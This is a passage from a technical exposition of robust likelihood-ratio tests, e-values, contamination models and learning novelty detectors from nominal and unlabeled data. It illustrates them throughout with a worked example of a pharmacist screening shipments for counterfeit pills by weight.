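For the pills, ρ is about 0.73 without contamination and 0.83 for the least favorable pair at ε = 5%, so each further pill cuts the error by about 27% and 17% respectively. An asymptotically minimax test is built on the pair of distributions, one from each neighborhood, for which the error declines most slowly. The paper proves that a pair that is least favorable for a single observation is least favorable for every sample size and also solves this asymptotic problem. Conversely, if the asymptotic solution is unique and a finite-sample pair exists, the two coincide. One can therefore find the pair by calculus, whereas Huber had to guess its form. The calculation does not prove that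 a finite-sample pair exists, but the paper proves this separately for the two one-sided bands.

The same method gives a pair for total variation neighborhoods of different sizes. If the pharmacist allows 2% for A and 8% for B, the bounds for the pills are 0.31 and 8. The paper also argues from symmetry that the two bounds must be reciprocals when the sizes are equal, but this argument holds only if exchanging the hypotheses leaves the problem unchanged, as with two normal distributions of equal spread. For the pills at 5% each, the paper's own equations give bounds of 0.27 and 5, whose product is 1.36 instead of 1.

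### Divergence balls

A neighborhood can also consist of every distribution G whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal P, the average of log(g/p) under G, is at most some radius. These balls have no pair that is least favorable for all sample sizes, and the pill example shows why. Within a radius of 0.01 around A, the probability of "very heavy" can reach 4.3%, under a distribution that gives "heavy or very heavy" 12.1%. The probability of "heavy or very heavy" can reach 14.5%, but under a distribution that gives "very heavy" only 2.9%. The worst distribution therefore depends on the threshold. In Huber's model, placing all the false readings in the very heavy class maximizes both probabilities.

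A randomized test can still be minimax for a single observation. But a product of likelihood ratios does not preserve the randomization, so the result does not extend to several observations.

Gül (2026) solved the remaining problem, the asymptotic one, in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*. The solution covers Kullback-Leibler balls and a wider family, the α-divergences, which approach the Kullback-Leibler divergence as α approaches 1. The least favorable densities have no simple closed form. Each depends on the ratio of the two densities, which must be found numerically together with several constants.

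Gül computed the solutions for normal distributions with means −1 and 1. The robust test raises likelihood ratios below 1 and lowers those above 1, even for moderate readings that Huber's test leaves unchanged. In a plot, the curve of the ratio looks rotated clockwise and flattened at the ends. The effect is stronger for smaller α.

"Clipped" is only partly accurate for these curves. Gül's equations keep the ratio within finite bounds when α is below 1, but for the Kullback-Leibler ball they let it grow without limit, though very slowly. With u = ½, it grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the original ratio. A sufficiently extreme reading can therefore still outweigh many ordinary ones. The Kullback-Leibler ball also excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under the nominal distribution. It is better suited to a model that is slightly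 wrong everywhere than to occasional faults, such as a scale that sometimes sticks.

Gül also corrected an older result. In the 1990s Dabak and Johnson had proposed a test for Kullback-Leibler balls that is simpler to compute. In a numerical example with radius 0.01, Gül found distributions inside the balls under which the test's errors decline more slowly than under its supposed worst case, so the test is not asymptotically minimax in the Neyman-Pearson sense. It is still asymptotically minimax for the expected number of observations in a sequential test.

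### E-values and stopping at any time

An e-value is the value of a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

For clean readings of A's pills, the plain likelihood ratio averages 1. If 5% of the readings are falsely very heavy, with a ratio of 20, the average rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. A gambler who reinvested the winnings would then, on average, nearly double the stake with each pill, even though the pills are A's. The clipped ratio averages 0.76 for clean readings and at most 1 under contamination, so it is an e-value for the whole neighborhood. Saha and Ramdas proved that the likelihood ratio of a least favorable pair always has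 this property.

The product of successive clipped ratios is then a supermartingale under the null hypothesis, meaning that its expected next value, given everything observed so far, is no higher than its current value. The earlier threshold of 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%, is therefore valid at any stopping time. If the pharmacist stops as soon as the product reaches 20, its average value at stopping is still at most 1 under the null, because the product starts at 1 and no stopping rule can raise its expected value. At most 5% of such series can therefore reach 20, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 1.

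As with Huber's fixed-sample test, the contaminating source may react to earlier readings, as long as each reading's conditional distribution stays within the neighborhood.

Such a test can reject the null hypothesis but never accepts it. If the pills are B's, the evidence grows until the test rejects, and the clipped ratio has the fastest guaranteed growth. In the worst case at ε = 5%, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of 0.75 per pill, so it takes roughly four or five pills to reach the rejection threshold of 3.0, the logarithm of 20. With clean pills, the plain ratio gains 1.33 per pill and needs two or three.

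Saha and Ramdas extended the method to composite hypotheses, which contain many distributions even before contamination. If the two hypotheses have a least favorable pair, one can build Huber's neighborhoods around that pair and use the resulting clipped ratio. For example, in a test of a normal mean of at most 0 against a mean of at least 1, the pair consists of the normal distributions with means 0 and 1, and the earlier limits of ±0.95 on the log ratio still apply.

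If no such pair exists, they start from the ratio of the alternative to roughly the closest member of the null hypothesis in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and make that ratio robust. The limit on false alarms holds without any conditions on the hypotheses. The evidence for power is weaker. Under some assumptions, the growth rate approaches the best nonrobust rate as ε goes to zero, but they do not prove the test optimal at any fixed ε. They report that their simulations agreed with the theory and that the test performed reasonably in practice.

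### An alternative that nobody specified

A test of A against B may be useless if the pills come from a third producer. Suppose that producer's pills are 20% light, 70% medium, 8% heavy and 2% very heavy. In the minimax test of A against B, with 5% substitution allowed for each, medium pills count in favor of A. The log evidence against A therefore falls by an average of 0.41 per pill, and the test will probably never reject A.

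The 2026 test by Saha and Ramdas can handle this case because it learns the alternative from earlier observations. The best possible growth rate equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the nearest member of the null hypothesis. Here it is 0.28 per pill, so a tester who knew the third producer's distribution would need about 11 pills for the evidence to reach 20. The learned test approaches this rate, but the earlier bound on the evidence lost while learning guarantees an average log evidence of 3.0 only after 46 pills.

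The hardest alternatives lie just outside the null neighborhood, where the growth rate Γ is close to zero. For these, Saha and Ramdas built a second process whose expected waiting time grows in proportion to log log(1/Γ)/Γ, the slowest growth possible. Averaging the two processes gives a single test with both guarantees, and its log evidence is at most log 2, or about 0.7, below that of either process.

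### When a slightly higher ε requires far more data

The size of the neighborhood is usually a guess, and Vallinayagam and colleagues studied how much depends on it. They define the required sample size as the smallest n for which the worst-case false alarm and miss rates can add up to at most 10%. Up to constant factors it equals 1/H², where

H² = Σ (√q0(x) − √q1(x))²

is the squared Hellinger distance between the members of the least favorable pair.

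Their main example has three outcomes and a small number a that sets the scale:

| Outcome | P0 | P1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ − 10a |
| 2 | ½ | ½ + 8a |
| 3 | 0 | 2a |

The third outcome is rare, but without contamination it proves that the observation came from P1. It contributes a term of order a to H², while the other two outcomes contribute only terms of order a². Once ε reaches 2a/(1 + 2a), or about 2a, an adversary can add enough false third outcomes under P0 to make them as common there as under P1, and they no longer provide evidence for either hypothesis. The tester must then rely on the small differences in the probabilities of the other two outcomes, which requires a sample size of order 1/a².

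If ε is lower by a^(1+t), for some t between 0 and ½, the adversary cannot fully neutralize the third outcome, and the required size is only of order 1/a^(1+2t). As a approaches zero, so does the relative change in ε, yet the ratio of the two sample sizes grows without limit. Vallinayagam and colleagues call this a polynomial jump. A similar jump occurs when the third outcome has probability a under P0 and 3a under P1, so the effect does not depend on the zero in the table.

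The sharpness of the jump depends on a. The values of 1/H² below indicate the required sample sizes for two choices of a, with ε given as a percentage of the level that neutralizes the third outcome.

| Contamination level | a = 0.001 | a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 4,100 | 5.8 million |
| 90% | 14,000 | 190 million |
| 100% | 16,000 | 16 billion |

The last tenth of the contamination raises the required sample size by about a tenth when a = 0.001 and more than eightyfold when a = 0.000001. The theorem is correct about the limit, but in this example tiny changes in ε cause drastic jumps only when the two hypotheses are nearly identical and samples are enormous. The increase from 480 to 16,000, caused by a contamination level of only 0.2%, is a more ordinary danger.

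The paper also proves limits on the instability. As long as ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance TV between P0 and P1, the required sample size lies between the orders 1/TV and 1/TV², so the worst jump is quadratic. Changing ε by less than about ε² alters the sample size only by a constant factor. Contamination also changes it by at most a constant factor while ε is below one ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between P0 and P1. This last threshold is easy to calculate, and is 5.9% for the two kinds of pill and 2.6% for the normal distributions with means 0 and 1.

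### A test calibrated to too low an ε

Overestimating ε makes the test need more data than necessary, but underestimating it can make the test fail. Suppose the tester in the three-outcome example calibrates the clipped test to a contamination level slightly below the one at which the third outcome stops counting as evidence. The test then treats each occurrence of that outcome as weak evidence for P1, although the true contamination makes it equally common under both hypotheses. In a contaminated sample from P0, this misleading evidence accumulates faster than the other two outcomes can offset it, so the false alarm rate approaches 1 as the sample grows.

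Vallinayagam and colleagues say in summary that the two error rates add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than deciding without looking at the data. They formally prove that at least one of the two rates tends to 1. The theorem holds for addition, deletion and substitution, even when the relative error in ε shrinks to zero along with a.

At a fixed a, only a large enough mistake in the assumed contamination level makes the test fail. Under Huber's contamination, the test fails if the assumed level is about a third too low when a = 0.001, or just over 1% too low when a = 0.000001.

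In the normal example, the test tolerates a much larger error in the assumed contamination level. The test calibrated to 5% gives a clean nominal reading an average score of −0.32 and the worst false reading a score of +0.95. The sum favors P0 until the share of false readings reaches 0.32/(0.32 + 0.95), or about 25%. That is five times the assumed level and close to the 28% at which every test fails. Nearly all readings carry some evidence here, so the test does not depend on one rare outcome as it does in the three-outcome example.

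### Different adversaries at the same ε

At the same ε, an adversary who substitutes samples can do much more harm than one who only adds or only deletes them. In the three-outcome example, substitution at level a is enough to make the third outcome useless for telling P0 from P1, because the adversary can halve its probability under P1 and raise its probability under P0 to the same value. The test then needs on the order of 1/a² samples, compared with 1/a under addition or deletion.

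Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that rescaling ε removes these differences, up to constant factors in the sample size. A test that withstands substitution at ε needs no more data than one that withstands addition at 2ε, or deletion at slightly more than 2ε. A test that withstands addition at ε needs no more data than one that withstands deletion at slightly more than ε. The constants do not depend on P0 and P1, but the results require ε to be small, in particular at most a quarter of the total variation distance.

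The proofs compare how tightly the test must clip under each adversary, because the neighborhoods do not generally contain one another after such a rescaling. For a practitioner, the exact mechanism of corruption therefore matters less than a generous bound on its size.

An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample before changing it, which Huber's model forbids. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that, again up to constant factors, a test against an adaptive adversary at contamination level ε needs at least as much data as one against a blind adversary at slightly less than ε, and at most as much as one against a blind adversary at slightly more than ε. The lower bound holds because an adaptive adversary can imitate a blind one, since the number of readings a blind adversary corrupts in a large enough sample rarely exceeds its average by much. The upper bound follows from clipping, since replacing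 one reading can shift the total by at most the distance between the two clips.

In the normal example that distance is 1.9. If the adversary sees 100 readings from P0 and then replaces five, the sum rises by at most 9.5 from an average of about −32 before the attack. The false alarm rate is then at most about 0.03%, compared with roughly 0.01% for the worst blind contamination at 5%.

The similarity is limited because the required sample size can jump as ε increases, so "slightly more than ε" may still mean far more data. The result also covers only tests between two fixed distributions. Earlier work cited by Vallinayagam and colleagues found that an adaptive adversary can raise the sample size required to test the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution polynomially at the same ε.

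### Guessing ε, and learning P0 and P1

A practitioner who can only place ε within a range should calibrate the test to the upper end. The neighborhoods for smaller values lie inside the one for the largest, so this test is minimax for the whole range. It needs more data, and the tester can estimate how much more by computing H² at several values of ε before collecting the sample. It also helps to calculate the share of false readings at which the average score changes sign, as in the normal example. If that share is only slightly above the assumed ε, the test depends on an accurate guess of ε.

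These checks assume that P0 and P1 are known. If they have to be estimated and there are only a few discrete classes, the tester can add the estimation error to ε. If an estimated distribution is within η of the true one in total variation, the substitution neighborhood of size ε + η around the estimate contains every distribution within ε of the true one. Estimating the probabilities of A's four weight classes from 100 pills gives an average error of about 5%, which is as large as the contamination allowance used so far. With 1,000 pills, the error is about 1.7%.

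For continuous data, the empirical distribution of the sample cannot serve as the estimate, because its total variation distance from any continuous distribution is 1, the maximum. A smoothed density may be much closer, but how close depends on assumptions about the true density, and for images or text a trustworthy bound on η is rarely available. Without such a bound, the theorems give no guarantee for a test built on learned distributions.

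Estimating the frequency of a rare outcome can take many observations even in simple cases. In the three-outcome example with a = 0.001, the third outcome has a frequency of 0.2% under P1. Estimating that frequency with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 50,000 reference observations from P1, about three times the roughly 16,000 listed in the table for the test itself.

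## Theorems on learning a detector from nominal and unlabeled data

A novelty detector usually has no labeled observations from P1. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) showed that an unlabeled sample can be used instead. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the reference sample from the unlabeled sample, even though most of the unlabeled points may be nominal. With enough data, this yields the best detector for the novelties in the unlabeled sample, without needing to know their share π. Blanchard and colleagues extended the theory the following year.

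### The best test against the mixture

The unlabeled data have the density pX = (1 − π)p0 + πp1. Dividing by p0 gives

pX(x)/p0(x) = (1 − π) + π × p1(x)/p0(x).

For any π above zero, the right-hand side rises with the likelihood ratio p1/p0, so both ratios rank observations in the same order. The best test flags observations from the top of this ranking until the false alarm rate reaches α, and the false alarm rate depends only on P0. The best test of P0 against the mixture is therefore also the best test against P1. Changing π changes the threshold but not which observations the test flags.

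The table applies this to the counterfeiter who makes mostly medium pills, with counterfeits making up 20% of the shipment.

| Weight class | Genuine (P0) | Counterfeit (P1) | Shipment (PX) | P1/P0 | PX/P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 5% | 49% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | 42% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Heavy | 8% | 3% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Very heavy | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

Both ratios rank medium pills first, followed by very heavy, heavy and light ones. But the pharmacist can estimate PX/P0 without having identified a counterfeit, by weighing some pills known to be genuine and some from the shipment.

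The result also follows from counting flagged points. A detector with false alarm rate A and detection rate D flags a share (1 − π)A + πD of the unlabeled data, so among detectors with the same A, the one that flags the most unlabeled points has the highest D. This suggests choosing the detector that flags the most unlabeled points among those that flag at most a share α of the reference sample. This is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, which means learning a classifier that minimizes the error on one class under a limit on the error on the other. Any algorithm for it produces a novelty detector when given the reference sample as one class and the unlabeled sample as the other.

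The rule can select a worse detector if the learner has few to choose from. Suppose π = 10% and α = 10%, and only two detectors are available. One has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 60% of novelties, so it flags 10.5% of the unlabeled data. The other has a false alarm rate of 10% and catches 50%, so it flags 14%. The rule selects the second, although it is worse on both counts. Blanchard and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some detector with a false alarm rate of exactly α has the lowest miss rate among detectors whose false alarm rate is at most α. The assumption holds if the learner can always enlarge a flagged region until the false alarm rate reaches α, or can choose at random between detectors.

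### Novelties where nominal data are dense

A low-density detector implicitly assumes that novelties are spread evenly over the nominal range. Otherwise, it is optimal at every threshold only if p1/p0 rises wherever p0 falls. Blanchard and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a density threshold is optimal.

Suppose a counterfeiter makes pills with a very precise machine. Genuine pill weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while counterfeit weights have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a low-density detector flags weights more than 1.96 from the mean and catches practically no counterfeits. The best test flags weights within 0.063 of the mean and catches 47%. The two detectors rank pills in opposite orders, with AUROCs of 0.06 and 0.94. A single counterfeit looks ordinary, but if 10% of the shipment is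 counterfeit, the density of the unlabeled weights at the mean is 1.9 times the nominal density.

Better density estimates would not help. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that densities depend on the coordinates used to express the data. If the pharmacist records each weight as a percentile among genuine pills, the nominal density becomes constant and every pill gets the same score. Other invertible transformations can produce almost any ranking. The likelihood ratio stays the same because a change of coordinates multiplies p0 and p1 by the same factor at each point.

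*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density thresholds in principle by showing that they also maximize AUROC if novelties are uniform over the nominal range, and that some representations of the data satisfy this condition. This is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's result. The representation that makes the novelties uniform depends on P1, so choosing it requires information about the novelties that a reference sample alone does not contain.

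### The cost of a small novelty share

A detector learned from finite data only approximates the best one, and its errors matter more when π is small. Let s be the share of unlabeled points by which the detector falls short of the best possible number of flags, and let t be its false alarm rate minus α. Solving the formula for flagged points gives

loss in detection rate = [s + (1 − π)t] / π.

Blanchard and colleagues state this as an upper bound, with t replaced by the largest excess the detector may have. If the false alarm rate is exactly α, a shortfall of one percentage point in flagged unlabeled data lowers the detection rate by 2 points at π = 0.5 and by 20 points at π = 0.05. At π = 0.05, novelties make up only 5% of the sample, so one percentage point of the sample is a fifth of them. If the false alarm rate is also one point too high, the detection rate falls by 3 and 39 points.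 Because the formula is an equality, no sharper proof can remove the factor 1/π.

The finite-sample theorem combines this formula with known results on Neyman-Pearson classification. It concerns a class of detectors with VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. Let m be the size of the reference sample, n that of the unlabeled sample, and

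w(k) = √[(V log k + log(1/δ)) / k].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most a constant times w(m), and the miss rate exceeds the lowest in the class by at most a constant times (w(m) + w(n))/π. (The published false alarm bound has n in place of m, apparently a slip, since only the reference sample can limit that error.)

Detectors that divide a plane by a straight line, for example, have V = 3. With δ = 5% and the unspecified constant set to 1, limiting their extra misses to 10 percentage points takes about 57,000 observations in each sample at π = 0.5 and about 8 million at π = 0.05. Blanchard and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be too loose for practical use and that the exact minimization is computationally infeasible. Their experiments used a simpler method based on density estimates.

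The theorem is valuable mainly because it guarantees that the learned detector approaches the best possible detector for any P1, provided the class of detectors grows suitably with the samples. A density threshold can remain far from optimal no matter how large the reference sample is. Unlabeled data are essential here, whereas in ordinary classification with labels from both classes, additional unlabeled data typically improve the error bounds only slightly.

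The theorem also bounds the loss in precision, and these bounds are less affected by a small novelty share π. Precision is the share of accepted points that are truly nominal, or the share of flagged points that are truly novel. For accepted points, the factor in front of the bound is at most 1/[(1 − π)(1 − α)], which is close to 1 when π and α are small. For flagged points, it is at most 1/[(1 − π)α], which is about 20 when α = 5% and π is small, and does not grow further as π approaches zero.

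### When the unlabeled sample contains no novelties

When π = 0, the ratio pX/p0 equals 1 everywhere, and the unlabeled sample contains no information about P1. A classifier trained to separate the nominal and unlabeled samples can learn only chance differences between them, so its flags are no better than random guesses. A low-density detector may do better if its assumption about novelties is roughly right.

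Scott and Blanchard proposed a hybrid that adds a small share u of artificial points to the unlabeled data, drawn uniformly from a bounded region that contains the nominal data. In their analysis the artificial points replace a share u of the unlabeled ones, while in practice one would append them. If g is the uniform density, the ratio that the classifier estimates becomes

(1 − u)(1 − π) + (1 − u)π × p1/p0 + u × g/p0.

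When π is zero, only the last term varies, and the classifier learns to flag points where the nominal density is low. When π is well above u, the term with p1/p0 usually dominates. Training does not require knowing which case applies.

Choosing u involves a trade-off. The next table gives an upper bound on the loss in detection rate, in percentage points, if the classifier falls one point short on the modified data and meets the false alarm limit exactly. At π = 0, the loss is measured against the best detector of uniform novelties.

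| Uniform share u | π = 0 | π = 5% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no guarantee | 20 | 2 |
| 1% | no useful limit | 40 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | no useful limit | 24 |

These are worst-case limits, and the actual losses may be much smaller. In theory, u should shrink as the samples grow, but more slowly than the classifier's error. A user who has some idea of where novelties might occur can draw the artificial points from another distribution.

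### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Machine learning researchers also study this setting as learning from positive and unlabeled examples, or PU learning. "Positive" means the labeled class. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) notes that in anomaly detection this class is the normal data, so a positive example is a nominal one.

PU learning usually aims instead to minimize the overall share of wrong decisions. That share equals (1 − π) times the false alarm rate plus π times the miss rate, so the best classifier depends on π. Several earlier methods that trained a classifier on the two samples therefore required π to be known or easy to estimate.

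In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) proved that this dependence is unavoidable. In their argument, all pills weigh the same and the share of counterfeits is either 5% or 95%. Both samples then consist of a single repeated weight, so a learner can't infer the share from them. Accepting every pill is wrong 5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, and flagging every pill does the reverse. Either choice therefore has 19 times the lowest possible error in one of the cases. In general, the factor is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller, and Mansouri and Ben-David give an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to it with enough data.

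The same example causes no difficulty when the goal is to limit false alarms. For α = 5%, the best detector flags 5% of the pills at random, which catches 5% of the counterfeits whatever their share. No detector can do better with these weights, and the learner does not need to choose between the two cases.

If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the learner can minimize the overall error, too, without knowing the share π. It picks the classifier that accepts the fewest unlabeled points among those that accept every reference point, which is Blanchard and colleagues' rule with α = 0. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an overall error of e takes at most on the order of V/e examples of each kind, compared with V/e² when no classifier is perfect and π is known. But when π is 5%, an overall error of 1% can still mean missing 20% of the novelties, so the factor 1/π remains.

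### When nominal data change between the samples

The reduction assumes a clean reference sample, and impure ones need a theory of their own. It also assumes that nominal data follow the same distribution in both samples. If the nominal part of the unlabeled sample has a different density q, the ratio becomes

pX/p0 = (1 − π) × q/p0 + π × p1/p0,

and the classifier responds to the change in nominal data as well as to novelties.

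Suppose producer A adjusts a machine, and its pills are now 50% light and 40% medium instead of 60% and 30%. Suppose also that 5% of the shipment comes from producer B. The ratio of shipment to reference frequencies is now 1.95 for very heavy pills, 1.3 for medium, 1.14 for heavy and 0.8 for light. At a nominal α of 10%, the pharmacist flags the very heavy pills and about a quarter of the medium ones, and ignores the heavy ones. This catches 45% of B's pills instead of 70%, and the false alarm rate on A's new pills is nearly 13%.

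*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024), which looks for new categories of nodes in a graph, reduces this problem by requiring the classifier to flag at least a set share of all unlabeled points. Training then minimizes the share of reference points that it flags. If the pharmacist sets the required share at 3.9% of the shipment, the classifier flags only the very heavy pills, about half of which are B's. This works because the novelties have raised the frequency of very heavy pills far more than the adjustment changed the frequency of any other class. If the pharmacist knows that no class of genuine pills has become more than a third more common, some of the extra very heavy pills must come from another source, while the extra medium and heavy pills could all be genuine.

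Without such a limit on the change, the data may not determine the answer. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) considers the case where the proportions of several known classes change and a novel class appears. Even if the distributions of the known classes and of the mixture are known exactly, they do not determine the proportions or the novel distribution. Separability conditions can restore identifiability, but according to the paper, they are hard to enforce in practice, and many common distributions, including the normal, violate them. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) also allows several known classes and gives a provably efficient method for when their distribution changes. With one known class, its problem is formally equivalent to PU learning under a distribution shift.

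Mansouri and Ben-David consider a reference sample that underrepresents some nominal data, in a setting where a perfect classifier exists. If every relevant region has at least a fraction r of its proper frequency, the number of reference examples needed grows in proportion to 1/r. For example, if one variety of pill appears in the reference sample a tenth as often as it should, about ten times as many reference pills are needed. The problem is much harder if the reference sample also contains kinds of data that no longer occur, because these can mislead the learner. The total number of examples may then have to grow exponentially with the number of measurements per item. With 20 measurements scaled between 0 and 1, and a margin of 0.1 around the boundary between the classes, the lower bound is on the order of 60 million examples.

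Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, let the unlabeled sample come from a different distribution than the deployment data. They require only that events common in the deployment data not be too rare in the unlabeled distribution. Formally, an event with probability v in the unlabeled distribution must have probability at most v^(1/q)/σ in the deployment data, for known constants q ≥ 1 and σ ≤ 1. For example, an unlabeled sample that is half deployment data and half unrelated data satisfies this with q = 1 and σ = ½.

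Every class with a finite VC dimension V is learnable under this condition. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows as V/(eσ)^(2q) for an overall error of e. With σ = ½ and e = 5%, this expression equals 1,600V for q = 1 and about 2.6 million V for q = 2. Minimizing the training error alone provably fails here, so Lee and colleagues solve a series of constrained problems instead. Their theorem assumes that a fixed rule in the class separates nominal from novel data perfectly, so it does not cover overlapping distributions such as the pill weights.

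Having enough data does not guarantee that the computation is feasible. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies the same setting with imperfect unlabeled data. It notes that a general method can take time of order d^K, where d is the number of measurements and K grows as a power of 1/e, even when the data are normally distributed and a flat boundary separates the classes. It also defines an exponent that characterizes how hard the computation is when the unlabeled data are normally distributed.

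In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) combine small labeled samples of both classes from the new conditions with larger ones from the old. A detector that meets the false alarm limit on old data may exceed it on new data, so they first look for the false alarm rate on the old data that corresponds to the desired limit on the new. They then use the old novelties to choose among the remaining detectors, unless the old novelties conflict with the new ones. If the old data are irrelevant, the error bound is as good as with the new data alone. The method needs labeled novelties, which the unlabeled setting does not provide.

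### When future novelties are different

A detector trained on one kind of counterfeit may later face another. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) showed that this is sometimes harmless, because very different novelty distributions can have the same best test. If nominal data follow N(0,1), the best test at α = 5% flags values above 1.645 for novelties from either N(1,1) or N(5,1). Two novelty distributions share the best test when their likelihood ratios against the nominal distribution rank observations in the same order. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) had already used a criterion of this type to prove that a learner can classify optimally under new conditions without labels from them, for a class of problems that includes some changes in the input distribution.

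The ranking can also change completely. If the later novelties follow N(−1,1), the old detector, which flags values above 1.645, catches 0.4% of them, while the best test catches 26%. A change in spread is enough to cause a loss of power relative to the best test. For novelties with mean 1 and standard deviation ½, the old detector catches 10%, while the best test, which flags values between about 1.18 and 1.49, catches 19%.

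When novelties appear in a region where neither nominal data nor earlier novelties occurred, the earlier data do not determine whether to flag that region. Two detectors that were equally good before may therefore differ greatly on the new novelties. Kalan and Kpotufe resolve this by considering only detectors that flag everything outside the nominal range. The uniform points in Scott and Blanchard's hybrid have a similar effect within the region they are drawn from.

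Even if the best test stays the same, a learner finds it more slowly from some novelties than from others. It has to locate the boundary at 1.645, where novelties from N(1,1) have a density of 0.32 and those from N(5,1) only 0.001. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this effect with a transfer exponent ρ, which is 1 in favorable cases and larger when a detector can do almost perfectly on the old novelties but poorly on the new ones.

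*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) turns this theory into a practical algorithm for the case where only the novelty distribution changes. Among the detectors that meet the false alarm limit and do nearly as well as possible on the few new novelties, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest error on the old ones. Its error bound is the smaller of two quantities. The first shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of new novelties. The second shrinks as m^(−1/(2ρ)), where m is the number of old novelties, down to a floor that depends on how poorly the best old detector performs on the new ones. Cutting the shrinking part of the second quantity by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many old novelties if ρ = 1, and 10,000 times as many if ρ = 2. In tests on rainfall and loan-default data, related old novelties improved the algorithm's performance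 and unrelated ones did not harm it.

These rates apply when the novelties are labeled. The result about shared best tests also holds for unlabeled samples, because a detector trained on a large enough mixture approaches the best test for the novelties in it.

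## Theorems on estimating the share of novelties

A detector that learns to separate reference data from unlabeled data can approach the best possible detector without knowing the novelty share π. But the pharmacist may still want to know how many pills are counterfeit, for example to decide whether to return the shipment. The share also affects how many of the flagged pills are counterfeit. Even unlimited data do not determine π without an assumption about the novelties.

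### Proper novelties

Take again the shipment in which 20% of the pills are counterfeit, mostly of medium weight. It contains 49% light, 42% medium, 7% heavy and 2% very heavy pills, compared with 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% for A's own pills. A pharmacist who knew all these frequencies exactly still could not infer the 20%. Perhaps the whole shipment is counterfeit, and the counterfeiter happens to produce this mix of weights. Blanchard and colleagues state the problem in general form. If PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1, then for any γ up to 1 − π it is also true that

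PX = (1 − π − γ)P0 + (π + γ)P1′, with P1′ = (πP1 + γP0)/(π + γ).

The second formula counts some nominal data as novel, which changes the explanation but not the data.

However, at least 18.3% of the shipment must be counterfeit. Genuine pills can make up at most 49/60, or 81.7%, because a larger share would include more light pills than the shipment contains. The true share of counterfeits is higher than 18.3% because 5% of them are light, so one twelfth of them could be a random selection of A's pills, judging by weight.

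Blanchard and colleagues call P1 a proper novelty distribution if it contains no such hidden nominal component, meaning that it is not a mixture of P0 and some other distribution. They proved that every PX different from P0 has exactly one decomposition into P0 and proper novelties, and that its novelty share π\* is the smallest possible. In terms of densities,

π\* = 1 − min pX/p0 = π × (1 − min p1/p0),

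where the minimum ignores sets of points that have probability zero under P0. The novelties are proper, and π\* equals π, when p1/p0 comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. Later papers call this condition irreducibility.

The condition holds whenever some nominal data lie where novelties never occur. It can also hold when both occur everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the nominal one has at least as large a variance. The condition fails if the novelties have the larger variance. For example, if nominal data follow N(0,1) and novelties have the same mean but twice the standard deviation, p1/p0 never falls below ½, so a true share of 20% looks like 10%.

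### A lower bound from any detector

Any detector gives a lower bound on π. Let R_0 be its false alarm rate, R_1 its miss rate and R_X the fraction of unlabeled data that it accepts as nominal. The fraction it flags is

1 − R_X = (1 − π)R_0 + π(1 − R_1) ≤ (1 − π)R_0 + π.

Solving for π gives

π ≥ 1 − R_X/(1 − R_0).

If a detector flags 2% of nominal data and 10% of unlabeled data, the share of novelties π in the unlabeled data is at least 1 − 0.90/0.98, or about 8.2%. π equals this bound if the detector catches every novelty. If it misses half of them, π is 1/6, or about 16.7%.

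The bound equals π × [1 − R_1/(1 − R_0)], so it is close to π when the detector accepts a much smaller fraction of novelties than of nominal data. A detector can achieve this even if its false alarm rate is too high for finding individual novelties. In the shipment, flagging only medium pills gives a bound of 17.1%. Flagging everything except light pills causes false alarms on 40% of genuine pills but gives 18.3%, the best possible bound. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the best bound over all detectors equals π if the novelties are proper. If they are not, it equals π\*, which is still a lower bound on π.

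To allow for chance in finite samples, the confidence bound of Blanchard and colleagues adds a margin to the observed R_X and subtracts one from the observed 1 − R_0. For a single detector chosen in advance, these margins can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a frequency strays from its probability. With 10,000 observations in each sample, the margins are 1.4 percentage points, and the 8.2% becomes a bound of 5.5% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 observations, the margins are 4.3 points, and the bound is no longer above zero. Exact binomial limits are tighter and still give a bound of about 5% at this smaller sample size. Searching through many detectors for the best bound requires wider margins that hold for all of them at once.

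### Why there is no general upper bound

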